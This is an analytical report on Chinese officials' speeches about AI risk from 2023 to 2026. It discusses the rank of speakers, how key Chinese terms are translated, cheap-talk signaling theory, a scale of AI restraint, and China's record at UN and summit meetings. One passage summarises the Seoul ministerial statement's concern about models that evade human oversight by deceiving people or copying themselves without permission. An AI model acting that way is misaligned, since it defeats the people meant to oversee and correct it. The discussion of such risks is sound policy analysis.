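# Senior Chinese officials' speeches on AI risk at international forums

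## Who speaks for China on AI, and how a speech can be a signal

Since 2023, senior Chinese officials have warned foreign audiences about the dangers of artificial intelligence at the United Nations Security Council, the World Economic Forum in Davos and the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang have all given such speeches, and Foreign Ministry officials repeat the same themes in press conferences. Foreign governments and AI companies follow the speeches because Chinese firms build some of the world's most capable models, so a worldwide limit on the technology would have little effect without China's participation. Analysts disagree about whether the speeches show any willingness to accept such a limit.

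On 8 December 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whether China would agree to "a coordinated decision to slow the pace of AI development". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should not pause on its own without a verifiable global slowdown that included China. In the ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (2026), Mao calls for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and for cooperation at the UN, but does not answer yes or no. A newspaper could fairly report either that China wants AI kept under control or that it declined to commit to a slowdown. How much weight either headline deserves depends partly on a spokesperson's position in the Chinese system.

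### Ranks of speakers

Chinese official statements vary in authority. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (China Strategic Perspectives, 2013) examines how Beijing signals before it uses force. It describes three hierarchies: speeches by leaders, statements by state institutions, and commentary in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The people and outlets that comment most often on AI fit into these hierarchies roughly as follows.

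| Speaker | Office | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party general secretary and president | Highest |
| Li Qiang | Premier, head of the government | Top rung, below Xi |
| Ding Xuexiang | Vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee | Second rung by government post, close to the premier by party seat |
| Wang Yi | Foreign minister and Politburo member | Third rung as a minister, second by party seat |
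| Ambassadors and other senior diplomats | Foreign Ministry | Below ministers |
| Mao Ning, Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokespersons | Lowest institutional rung when answering reporters |
| Global Times | State-run newspaper | Outside the ranking |

A party post can give a speaker much more authority than their government title suggests. Godwin and Miller place the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, at the apex of every foreign and security decision. Ding sits on the committee, so a warning from him carries more weight than the title "vice premier" would suggest to a foreigner. It is also unlikely to be a personal opinion, because leaders are supposed to present one position on foreign policy. A reader can normally take any of them as voicing the leadership's consensus. A speaker's higher rank mainly shows how firmly the leadership has publicly committed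 to that consensus.

Lower-ranking officials speak for their ministry. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo delivered *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* in Xi'an as the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, addressing the UN's deputy secretary-general and other guests. Such a speech shows what the ministry is ready to say in public, but it is weak evidence that the Politburo has considered the subject.

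A statement issued in a spokesperson's name outranks a spokesperson's reply to a reporter at a briefing, which ranks lowest among official remarks. At the lowest levels, according to Godwin and Miller, Beijing may simply be putting its position on record. Mao's December reply was at this lowest level. If the government had wanted to say something weightier about a slowdown, the ministry could have issued a formal statement. Statements in the name of the People's Republic rank higher still, but are rare.

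The ranking dates from 2013 and was designed for interpreting military crises, where warnings can be compared with what followed. For example, China warned Vietnam in 1978 and attacked in February 1979. There is no similar set of AI cases for checking statements against outcomes, so the ranking is a better guide to who is speaking with authority than to what China will do next.

### Full texts, readouts, answers and editorials

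Readers can see what a speaker left out from the full text of a speech, but not from a readout, which is a government's own written summary of a meeting or speech. DigiChina's *Forum* collects specialists' comments on Xi's appearance at WAIC in July 2026. In it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. When two governments meet, each writes its own readout, and a promise may appear in only one of them.

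A statement's authority also depends on who published it. Godwin and Miller treat a leader's statement as fully authoritative once Chinese media have carried it, in Chinese or in official translation, because officials have vetted it by then. They advise caution about the wording of remarks reported only by foreign journalists.

A spokesperson's live answer at a press conference may still be scripted. At the December briefing, an Australian reporter asked Mao whether a man under arrest in Australia had spied for China's Ministry of State Security. Mao replied, "I am not familiar with that." Mao's answer on AI, by contrast, came in polished policy phrases, which suggests that it was prepared. An unscripted remark is harder to interpret because it may reveal an official's thinking or may be a slip.

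Newspapers then shorten these answers. Legal Daily's *外交部：人工智能技术发展要坚持向上向善、造福人类* (2026), with a headline about AI benefiting humanity, reproduced Mao's sentences on safeguards and the UN but left out the question, so its readers could not have known that anyone had asked about slowing down. Miller's *Valedictory*, an essay on how to read China's controlled media, recommends comparing different versions of the same statement because what an editor keeps or cuts is evidence of priorities.

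Foreign reports often mix Chinese government statements with newspaper commentary. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a global AI slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Castillo and Chan (2026) covered two Chinese responses for the Associated Press in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson on duty, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The newspaper Global Times ran an editorial dismissing the essay, and the Associated Press introduced the editorial under a subheading that attributed its accusation to "Beijing".

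Of the two, only Guo spoke for the government. Among newspapers, Godwin and Miller count only People's Daily commentary as authoritative, and only when the paper speaks as an institution. Global Times belongs to the same publisher, but Miller uses it as the prime example of a paper that has to sell copies and whose analytical value is debatable. Its editors still have to stay within the party's limits, so an editorial there is decent evidence of what the authorities will tolerate, but poor evidence of their decisions.

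### The Chinese words behind the English

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" is about systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, while "security" is about threats such as spies, leaks and unrest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation of a draft AI law for China that the translator had chosen between the two words case by case. In 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage what the Associated Press translated as "AI security risks", while diplomats at the UN talk about "AI safety". Both phrases almost certainly correspond to *anquan*.

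Observers disagree about how far the meaning of *anquan* has stretched. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports the view of Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that in policy documents the term has started to include foreign concerns, especially about existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put it more strongly: "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project advises caution, and cites as an example of "imagined convergence" a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. The word alone can't settle the argument, so a reader has to look for the particular danger a speaker attaches to it.

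"Development and security" (*fazhan* and *anquan*) is the leadership's standard pairing of economic and technological growth with protection from danger. A speaker can use it to endorse caution without ranking caution above growth. The order of words in such formulas can carry meaning. Miller recalls that Chinese media listed the "four modernizations", a set of national goals, in the same order until February 1981, when industry moved ahead of agriculture and stayed there. No official explained the change, but its consistency shows that it was deliberate.

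In February 2025, China launched a self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Foreign partners therefore see "safety" placed before "development", the reverse of the order Chinese officials see.

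*Kekong*, "controllable", appears in nearly every Chinese statement on AI. According to Arcesati, it can mean human control of a machine, but it can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who calls for controllable AI may mean a robot that obeys its operator, but also a chatbot that complies with censorship rules or a chip supply that the United States cannot cut off.

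*Shikong*, "loss of control", is narrower and comes closer to the foreign fear of AI escaping human direction. Xi is first known to have applied the term specifically to AI in his July 2026 WAIC speech, where he also distinguished inherent risks, which arise inside AI systems, from secondary risks, which follow from their use.

Chinese texts do not always specify what might get out of control, so a translator can end up deciding for the reader. *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China agree to a coordinated slowdown of AI development?"), a Global Times report by Zhang (2026), gives Mao's December answer in Chinese. The phrase is *fangfan shikong*, "guard against loss of control", which does not say control of what. The ministry's translators wrote "prevent it from getting out of control", where "it" can only be AI. An English reader pictures a machine out of control, but a Chinese reader could as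 easily think of the industry, since Mao's previous sentence was about the *development* of AI technology. The translators also turned the single word *anquan* into "safety and security", so AI researchers and intelligence officers could each find the term they expected.

### When talk carries information

Even an accurate translation doesn't show whether the speaker means what they said. Scholars call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it. A costly signal is a statement or act that a government would lose a lot by making, or by going back on, if it didn't mean it.

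*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the founding model of cheap talk. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by behaving differently, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

Suppose, for example, that a government's real willingness to limit AI falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that the government always wants foreigners to think it is 10 points more willing than it is. Foreigners cannot trust an exact figure, because the government would inflate it. But they can trust a choice between two vague messages, "below 30" and "above 30". They assume the middle of whichever range they hear, 15 or 65. A government at exactly 30 would like them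 to assume 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Governments below 30 do better with the lower message and governments above 30 with the higher one, so both tell the truth. If the wish to exaggerate grows to 25 points, foreigners learn nothing from either message. A speaker who uses vague language can therefore still be partly honest, provided that speaker and listener want roughly similar things.

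At the other extreme, the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. Listeners then learn nothing from the messages in any equilibrium, according to *Lecture 4* from a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024). Economists call such an equilibrium a "babbling equilibrium".

Speeches about AI risk to foreign audiences may reveal almost nothing about a government's plans, because a government gains from sounding responsible whatever it plans to do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China's leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share international concerns, particularly in markets they hope will adopt Chinese models.

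Take two invented states. The willing state would slow its AI development if others did, and the unwilling state would not. A listener who cannot tell them apart thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of facing the willing one. Giving a speech about the dangers of AI earns either state 5 units of goodwill and costs 1 unit of effort. Both come out 4 ahead, so both give the speech. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the speaker is willing, once the listener has heard the speech, is

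(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

The listener is exactly where they started, however moving the speech was.

The state might also be able to earn the same 5 units of goodwill by opening its data centres to foreign inspectors. A willing state would lose only 2 units from inspection, since it was prepared to slow down anyway. An unwilling state would lose 20, because inspectors would expose its plans or force it to drop them. Only the willing state would let inspectors in, so a listener who sees them arrive can be sure the state is willing. Real acts separate governments less clearly. If 90 per cent of willing states and 10 per cent of unwilling ones would let inspectors in, seeing them arrive would raise the listener's odds that the state is willing from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79 per cent.

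*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. In AI, cancelling a large data centre would be a sunk cost, and promising the domestic public a date for a slowdown would be an attempt to tie hands.

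Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so it is less obvious who would punish them. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, points to street protest. Anti-foreign demonstrations are risky for an authoritarian government and politically damaging to suppress, so a government that allows them shows foreigners that backing down would be dangerous. The case closest to restraint is a government that represses such protests. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's book, describes this as a credible signal of reassurance, because leaders spend political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad.

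Later work supports the idea that Chinese leaders answer to public opinion. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they also approved of bluster, meaning vague and ultimately empty threats, which qualifies the idea for vague speeches. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends the theory beyond street protest and argues that online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines in the 2012 standoff over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.

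All of that evidence concerns territorial disputes, where the public wants toughness. A promise of restraint on AI probably works differently. Breaking a promise to slow down might well please nationalists, in which case public opinion would not hold a leader to it. Keeping the promise while American companies pressed ahead would be unpopular, and so would be closer to the reassurance Weiss describes.

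Talk can be informative even when it has no obvious downside for the speaker. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a diplomatic threat is informative because it changes how other states see the speaker, and a state that is not resolved may prefer to avoid the consequences. An explicit offer on AI carries a similar but milder risk, since another government could accept it and ask for dates. If that risk kept one in five unwilling states from making such a speech, hearing one would raise the listener's estimate in the example above from 30 to about 35 per cent. This small gain depends on the speaker having offered something that others could accept.

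### Five levels of restraint

Restraint is any limit that a state accepts on building or using AI. A speaker can sound very grave while accepting almost no limits. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The scale below runs from the weakest form of restraint to the strongest. Its example sentences are invented and do not quote any Chinese official.

| Level | What the state does | Invented sentence |
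|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names a risk | "AI could slip out of human control, and all countries should take this seriously." |
| 2 | Regulates at home | "China will require companies to pass a safety test before they release a new model." |
| 3 | Limits certain uses by agreement | "China is ready to sign a treaty that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons." |
| 4 | Accepts a slower pace | "China will develop frontier AI more slowly if the United States does the same." |
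| 5 | Accepts a verified pause | "China will stop training frontier models for a year and admit inspectors, if the United States does too." |

The biggest step is from level 3 to level 4. A government can do everything in the first three rows and still build more capable models as fast as its engineers and chips allow. Safety tests may delay a company's release by some weeks as a side effect, but a government that requires them has not agreed to go slower. Under a verified pause, unlike a slower pace, development of frontier AI stops and each party can check that the others have stopped.

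The levels measure what the words would commit China to, not how credible they are. A leader could offer a verified pause as cheap talk, confident that Washington would refuse. A domestic rule that cost Chinese companies a lot of money would be a costly signal but would still be at level 2.

Reporters easily blur the upper levels, as three versions of the December question show. In the Foreign Ministry transcript, Amodei's condition is a verifiable global slowdown, which combines level 4 with the verification from level 5. In Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), a financial news item based on a report in The Paper, the Bloomberg reporter describes a global pause mechanism whose implementation others could verify, which is level 5. Zhang describes a coordinated slowdown agreement and doesn't mention verification, which is level 4. Mao's answer was much the same in all three, but a reader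 would judge it differently depending on which question it seemed to avoid.

Chinese diplomats do make definite commitments on other dangerous technologies. At the same briefing, Mao answered a question about the treaty banning nuclear weapons by restating that China would not use such weapons first and would keep its nuclear capabilities at the minimum that national security requires. China thereby rules out a specific act and accepts a limit on its capabilities. A comparable statement about AI, offered as part of an agreement, would rate at least level 3.

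## Chinese envoys at the UN Security Council and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can check what Chinese envoys say publicly at intergovernmental meetings on AI and whether they sign the final declaration. In the best-documented cases, listed below, China did not go beyond level 2 (domestic regulation) on the scale of restraint.

| Occasion | Speaker | Risk named | Remedy proposed | Declaration | Level |
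|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador | Misuse by terrorists; risks beyond human control | Testing; an ability to stop AI | None | 2 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | Unpredictable risks; misuse by terrorists and criminals | Testing by level of risk; human control; a UN-based institution | China's own text | 2 |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister | AI leaving human control | Risk management; a broad international mechanism | Signed | 2 |
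| Seoul, May 2024 | Delegation to the ministers' sessions | – | – | Not signed | – |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Unspecified "challenges" | AI for good; shared benefits; better global governance | Signed | 1 |

### Zhang Jun's "stop button"

On 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for testing over the whole life cycle of AI so that humankind could press a "stop button" at critical moments. He spoke in Chinese, and the term in the Council's Chinese record is *tingzhi jian*, "stop button". China's own English version, archived as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also has "stop". The Council's English record instead has "humankind has the ability to press the pause button at critical moments", which sounds like support for a pause.

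The difference matters because English speakers already associated "pause" with a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, and a reader of the English record could easily think that Zhang was backing this idea. The Chinese wording suggests an ability to stop a system in an emergency, which does not imply agreement to halt AI development.

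If China bound itself to Zhang's sentence, it would have to make developers test their systems and show that people can shut them down, which is a safety rule at level 2. The rule might cover training as well as finished products, since the life cycle of AI includes its development. But it would still be far from a verified pause, because Zhang did not say what counts as a critical moment or who would shut a system down, and a government can have the ability to stop AI without ever using it.

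Zhang came closer to a limit on building AI in his next sentence, where he asked leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". A regulator could turn that into a ban on certain models, but without a definition of "risky", a company could agree to the request without changing anything. Zhang also said that machines must not kill autonomously, which would have been a level 3 commitment if he had offered to put it in a treaty.

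Zhang did name loss of control as a danger. He compared AI to a runaway wild horse and wanted governments to prevent "risks beyond human control", three years before Xi's first known use of the word *shikong* about AI. But the only danger he called a significant threat to international peace was misuse, especially by terrorists and extremists. Near the end he said that in AI China would "continue to prioritize development". The usual pairing of development and security leaves open which comes first, but Zhang put development first, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a slower pace.

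Other speakers went further than Zhang. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI professor who briefed the Council as an expert, warned that AI carries "a risk of causing human extinction" and suggested a Council working group on the subject. Zhang thanked Zeng for the briefing but repeated neither the warning nor the suggestion. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI's use. Zhang made no such conditional commitment. Russia's representative, by contrast, rejected any supranational body to oversee AI. China was more open than Russia, since Zhang backed a "central coordinating role" for the UN and wanted governments to explore guiding principles.

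### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Because the initiative came from Xi, it outranks any ambassador's speech, and later envoys have cited it as China's position. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, described it in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* as the most comprehensive document China had issued on the international governance of AI.

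The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks developers to make sure that "AI always remains under human control". It proposes testing that varies with the level of risk, and systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It calls on countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. It gives development and security "equal emphasis", a more cautious balance than Zhang struck in July.

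Most of this is level 2. The parts on terrorism and military AI come closer to level 3, but they call for cooperation and a certain attitude without naming any use of AI that China would give up. Because the text contains no dates or thresholds, a government could endorse every paragraph and keep training larger models. Traceable systems might one day help inspectors verify an agreement, but the Initiative does not give foreign inspectors access to them.

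The most ambitious proposal is for a new international body. Even there the wording is careful: China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about establishing one. It also wants a gradual approach and decisions by consensus, which would give every participant something close to a veto. Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of institution China had in mind. (China has since founded one of its own, WAICO, in Shanghai.)

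Chinese diplomats later put more weight on spreading AI than on controlling it. In October 2024, China's delegation described the Initiative to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on those weapons. The delegation's statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), lists help for developing countries as one of the Initiative's core elements. It then cites a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had drafted for the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by consensus in July 2024 with 143 co-sponsors. China followed the resolution with a plan for cooperation on infrastructure, training, data and safety governance.

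The resolution is evidence that China can gather wide support at the UN when it wants to. But the resolution helps more countries build and use AI, so it doesn't count as restraint at any level. The delegation mentioned avoiding malicious use of AI in a single sentence about China's own approach.

### Signing at Bletchley Park, declining in Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI, which also attended, Wu called for AI to remain under human control. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, put this in its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not highlight it. In its report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation asks for more representation of developing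 countries and for stronger "technology risk management and control", a phrase that could cover anything from a data leak to an AI system acting outside human control.

China then signed a text with stronger warnings than Zhang or the Initiative had given. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warn of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" at the frontier of AI. They also say the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without anyone intending it.

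The signatories' commitments to act on it were much weaker. They would identify shared risks, build "risk-based policies" in their own countries and support a network of scientific research. Each could choose an approach to suit its national circumstances. These commitments are level 2, and loosely worded even for that level. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), a CNBC report, noted that the summit had produced no actual policy steps.

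The signature also did not require any Chinese company to change anything. The political risk was more visible for the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, whose predecessor Liz Truss criticised him for inviting China. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) collected analysts' views for Time magazine. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought that Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI, but also that joining the safety discussion might simply give China time to develop its own. Concordia AI was more positive and took the signature as a sign of "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues".

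Drexel also suggested that if China's leaders concluded that American export controls had made it impossible to keep up, they might really want strict international safety rules, as a way to slow the United States down. Other governments might find this self-interested motive easier to believe than a purely altruistic one. Robert Trager, whose work on diplomatic threats appeared in the previous section, thought that the two rivals could cooperate on AI without becoming friends. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on during the Cold War.

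At the next summit, in Seoul on 22 May 2024, China took part in the ministers' sessions (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation*, 2024). The Independent reported that China did not sign the ministers' statement. In that statement, 27 countries and the EU describe loss of control in much more detail than at Bletchley, mentioning models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission (AI Seoul Summit, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024).

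The ministers also recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models. They planned to help identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Thresholds matter for any later slowdown because a government that will slow down only when AI becomes dangerous first has to define "dangerous". None of the ministers promised to slow down, though, so China did not reject anything above level 2.

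Comparing the two summits helps rule out some explanations for China's refusal. Neither the Seoul text nor the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, gave the UN a central role. China might have resented being kept out of the leaders' session at Seoul, but according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the British hosts had also invited it only to the ministerial meeting at Bletchley. The most obvious remaining difference is the work on thresholds and outside evaluation, which would suggest that China was more willing to endorse a warning than to help set limits. But Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the Seoul list, so a country's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it objected.

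### Paris, New Delhi and the UN

China sent a more senior envoy, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit in February 2025. He was a vice premier, a member of the Politburo and Xi's special representative, but his reported remarks were the vaguest of the series. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he spoke of "opportunities and challenges", called for AI for good, deeper cooperation on innovation and better global governance, and invited the world's developers to a conference in Shanghai. The report does not mention human control, though Zhang may have raised it in a part of the speech that Xinhua left out, as Wu's case shows is possible.

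This does not show that Chinese leaders had stopped worrying about loss of control, because the hosts had changed the subject too. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, whereas the British had built their whole summit around it. Britain had also called the meeting where Zhang Jun gave his speech about the wild horse. Chinese envoys seem to talk most about losing control of AI when their hosts do, though there are too few cases to be sure. Paris was also a poor test of Drexel's idea, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model three weeks earlier and come close to the best American systems. Leaders in Beijing therefore had little reason to think that they could not keep up.

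China was one of more than 60 countries that signed the non-binding Paris declaration. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) quotes the declaration's aim of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A government can agree to all seven adjectives without accepting a limit, so the signature rates level 1. The United States did not sign, and within days Chinese media were using the contrast to promote Chinese policy. In the state-run China Daily, Cao's *China pursues AI to benefit all* (2025) argued that the American absence gave Xi's Initiative "greater relevance".

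At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, by contrast, both China and the United States endorsed the final declaration, which was again voluntary and set no limit on the development of frontier AI.

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 September 2025, when South Korea convened a high-level debate and China sent a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official readout, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), Ma said that the world "urgently needs to reach a consensus" on governing AI and presented Xi's Initiative as the guide. Two years earlier, Zhang Jun had called AI a technology in its early stages and asked governments to "explore" principles. Ma's language was more urgent, but other governments cannot tell from a call for consensus what China would agree to.

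In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all UN members can discuss civilian AI with companies and researchers. The Dialogue suits China's wish for a process open to developing countries, but it cannot impose rules and falls well short of the governing institution that the Initiative had raised as a possibility.

### What China asks for every time

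China's warnings vary between meetings, but it nearly always calls for broad international governance centred on the UN, an equal right for every country to develop AI, and an end to technology blocs. At Bletchley, Wu said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as an allusion to American controls on chip exports. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers.

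Zhang Jun had been blunter in July 2023. In Chinese, he attacked the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. The UN's English record has only "exclusive clubs". It also has him criticising "certain developed countries" for seeking technological hegemony, while China's English version has "a certain developed country". The Initiative likewise opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. According to Henshall, the United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi announced the Initiative, though Chinese officials had presumably drafted the text earlier.

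An equal right to develop AI is compatible with a slowdown that applies to everyone, but it makes some kinds of slowdown harder to accept. If American models are a year ahead when both countries stop, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts, and a Chinese negotiator could fairly say that the agreement had made an inequality permanent. China would probably want something in return, such as access to advanced chips or time to catch up. A slowdown that left the chip controls in place would conflict with two of China's oldest demands.

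The demand for a central UN role can be compatible with restraint. A slowdown in frontier AI would depend mainly on two countries, and a small group can make a deal first and take it to the UN afterwards. China was one of the few states that negotiated the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and it then voted for the Security Council resolution that endorsed the agreement. However, a government that wanted to avoid limits could insist on a negotiation among all 193 UN members, which could take years.

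## Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025: brakes and the accelerator

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, three weeks before the Paris summit, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver has to trust the brakes before stepping on the accelerator. Advocates of AI safety have since quoted the remark to show that Beijing takes the dangers seriously. It could be an argument for holding back until safeguards improve, or an argument that a country with good safeguards can go fast.

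Ding spoke on Tuesday 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration and DeepSeek's release of its R1 model. Cao and Xing (2025) reported in *Global unity stressed at Davos*, a China Daily article, that Ding was the first senior Chinese leader to address foreign concerns about China's economy and foreign policy since Trump's return. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times wrote a week later, in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (2025), that Trump and AI had dominated the meeting and that much of the discussion had been about DeepSeek. R1 probably came too late to influence what Ding said, but it soon made Chinese confidence about AI more credible.

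### The address and the answer

Ding's prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), does not mention brakes and contains no warning about AI. AI appears in the third of his four proposals for the world economy, as one of several "flourishing" technologies whose opportunities countries should seize. The only problem he mentions there is that poorer countries are falling behind, and he proposes helping them build AI so that they can "get on board the fast train of digital economic development". His fourth proposal is about global challenges, and his examples are climate change, food security and energy security. In that proposal he also uses the standard pairing of security and development, but applies it to wars and regional conflicts rather than AI.

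The World Economic Forum's transcript, *Davos 2025* (2025), has the same passages on AI but ends before Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, asked Ding some questions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account of the answers the next day. One readout, *Ding Xuexiang on Improving Global Governance and Safeguarding the International Order* (2025), is about preventing a divided world. The readout with his remark about brakes, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), is on the website of the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai.

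According to the ministry, Schwab asked how AI and other innovations could "better serve the well-being of all humanity". An answer to that question didn't need to include a warning, so Ding seems to have raised the risks unprompted, unless the ministry reworded the question. His answer was almost certainly prepared, since it includes a count of China's scientific partners (more than 160 countries and regions) and several stock phrases of Chinese policy.

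Because of Ding's rank, his answer on AI risk counts as the leadership's position. But Chinese officials chose trade, multilateralism and the Chinese economy as the topics of his prepared speech, and he discussed AI risk only when taking questions.

### What Ding said about the brakes

At least four English versions of the sentence are in circulation. One is the ministry's, and Cao (2025) gives another in the China Daily article *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a third in what it labels a transcript, but the text follows the ministry's readout almost sentence by sentence and is probably a translation of the Chinese version. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, gives the fourth in a 2025 Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, which links the quotation to the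 Chinese government's website.

| Version | The brakes | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | "not sure the brake is functional" | "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" |
| Cao | "don't have control over the brakes system" | "can't confidently press the accelerator" |
| Geopolitechs | "not well controlled" | "cannot confidently step on the accelerator" |
| Tse | "isn't under control" | "can't step on the accelerator with confidence" |

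Three of the four versions mention control where the ministry's English has "functional", so the Chinese original very probably does too. If so, the sentence is closer to the usual Chinese call for "controllable" AI. In the ministry's version, the driver has a more specific fear that the brakes might fail.

In all four, the driver lacks confidence. Shortening this to a rule that one must not accelerate without brakes makes it stronger than anything in the table, because it turns the driver's unease into a prohibition and doubtful brakes into missing ones. The car is also already on the expressway, and a nervous driver who keeps off the accelerator may carry on at the same speed. Even a strict version of the rule would therefore forbid speeding up without requiring anyone to stop.

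### The rest of the answer

People cite Ding's remark as a safety warning, but he says little about what might go wrong. He says that AI "may also turn into a source of risks" without naming any. At Davos a year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had at least said that humans must control the machines and not the reverse, as Caixin reported in *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). Zhang Jun had named terrorists and "risks beyond human control" at the Security Council. Ding uses the phrase "Pandora's box", and Cao adds "uncontrollable risks" but does not present those words as a quotation from Ding.

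He is more specific about what AI is for, saying China is developing it "mainly" to drive economic transition, achieve modernization and improve the lives of more than 1.4 billion people. Read literally, this is a different aim from building the most capable model first. A government that mostly wants AI in factories and hospitals might give up less by accepting a limit on frontier AI. But it might also see less need for a limit, and it would still want the better models that make factories and hospitals more productive.

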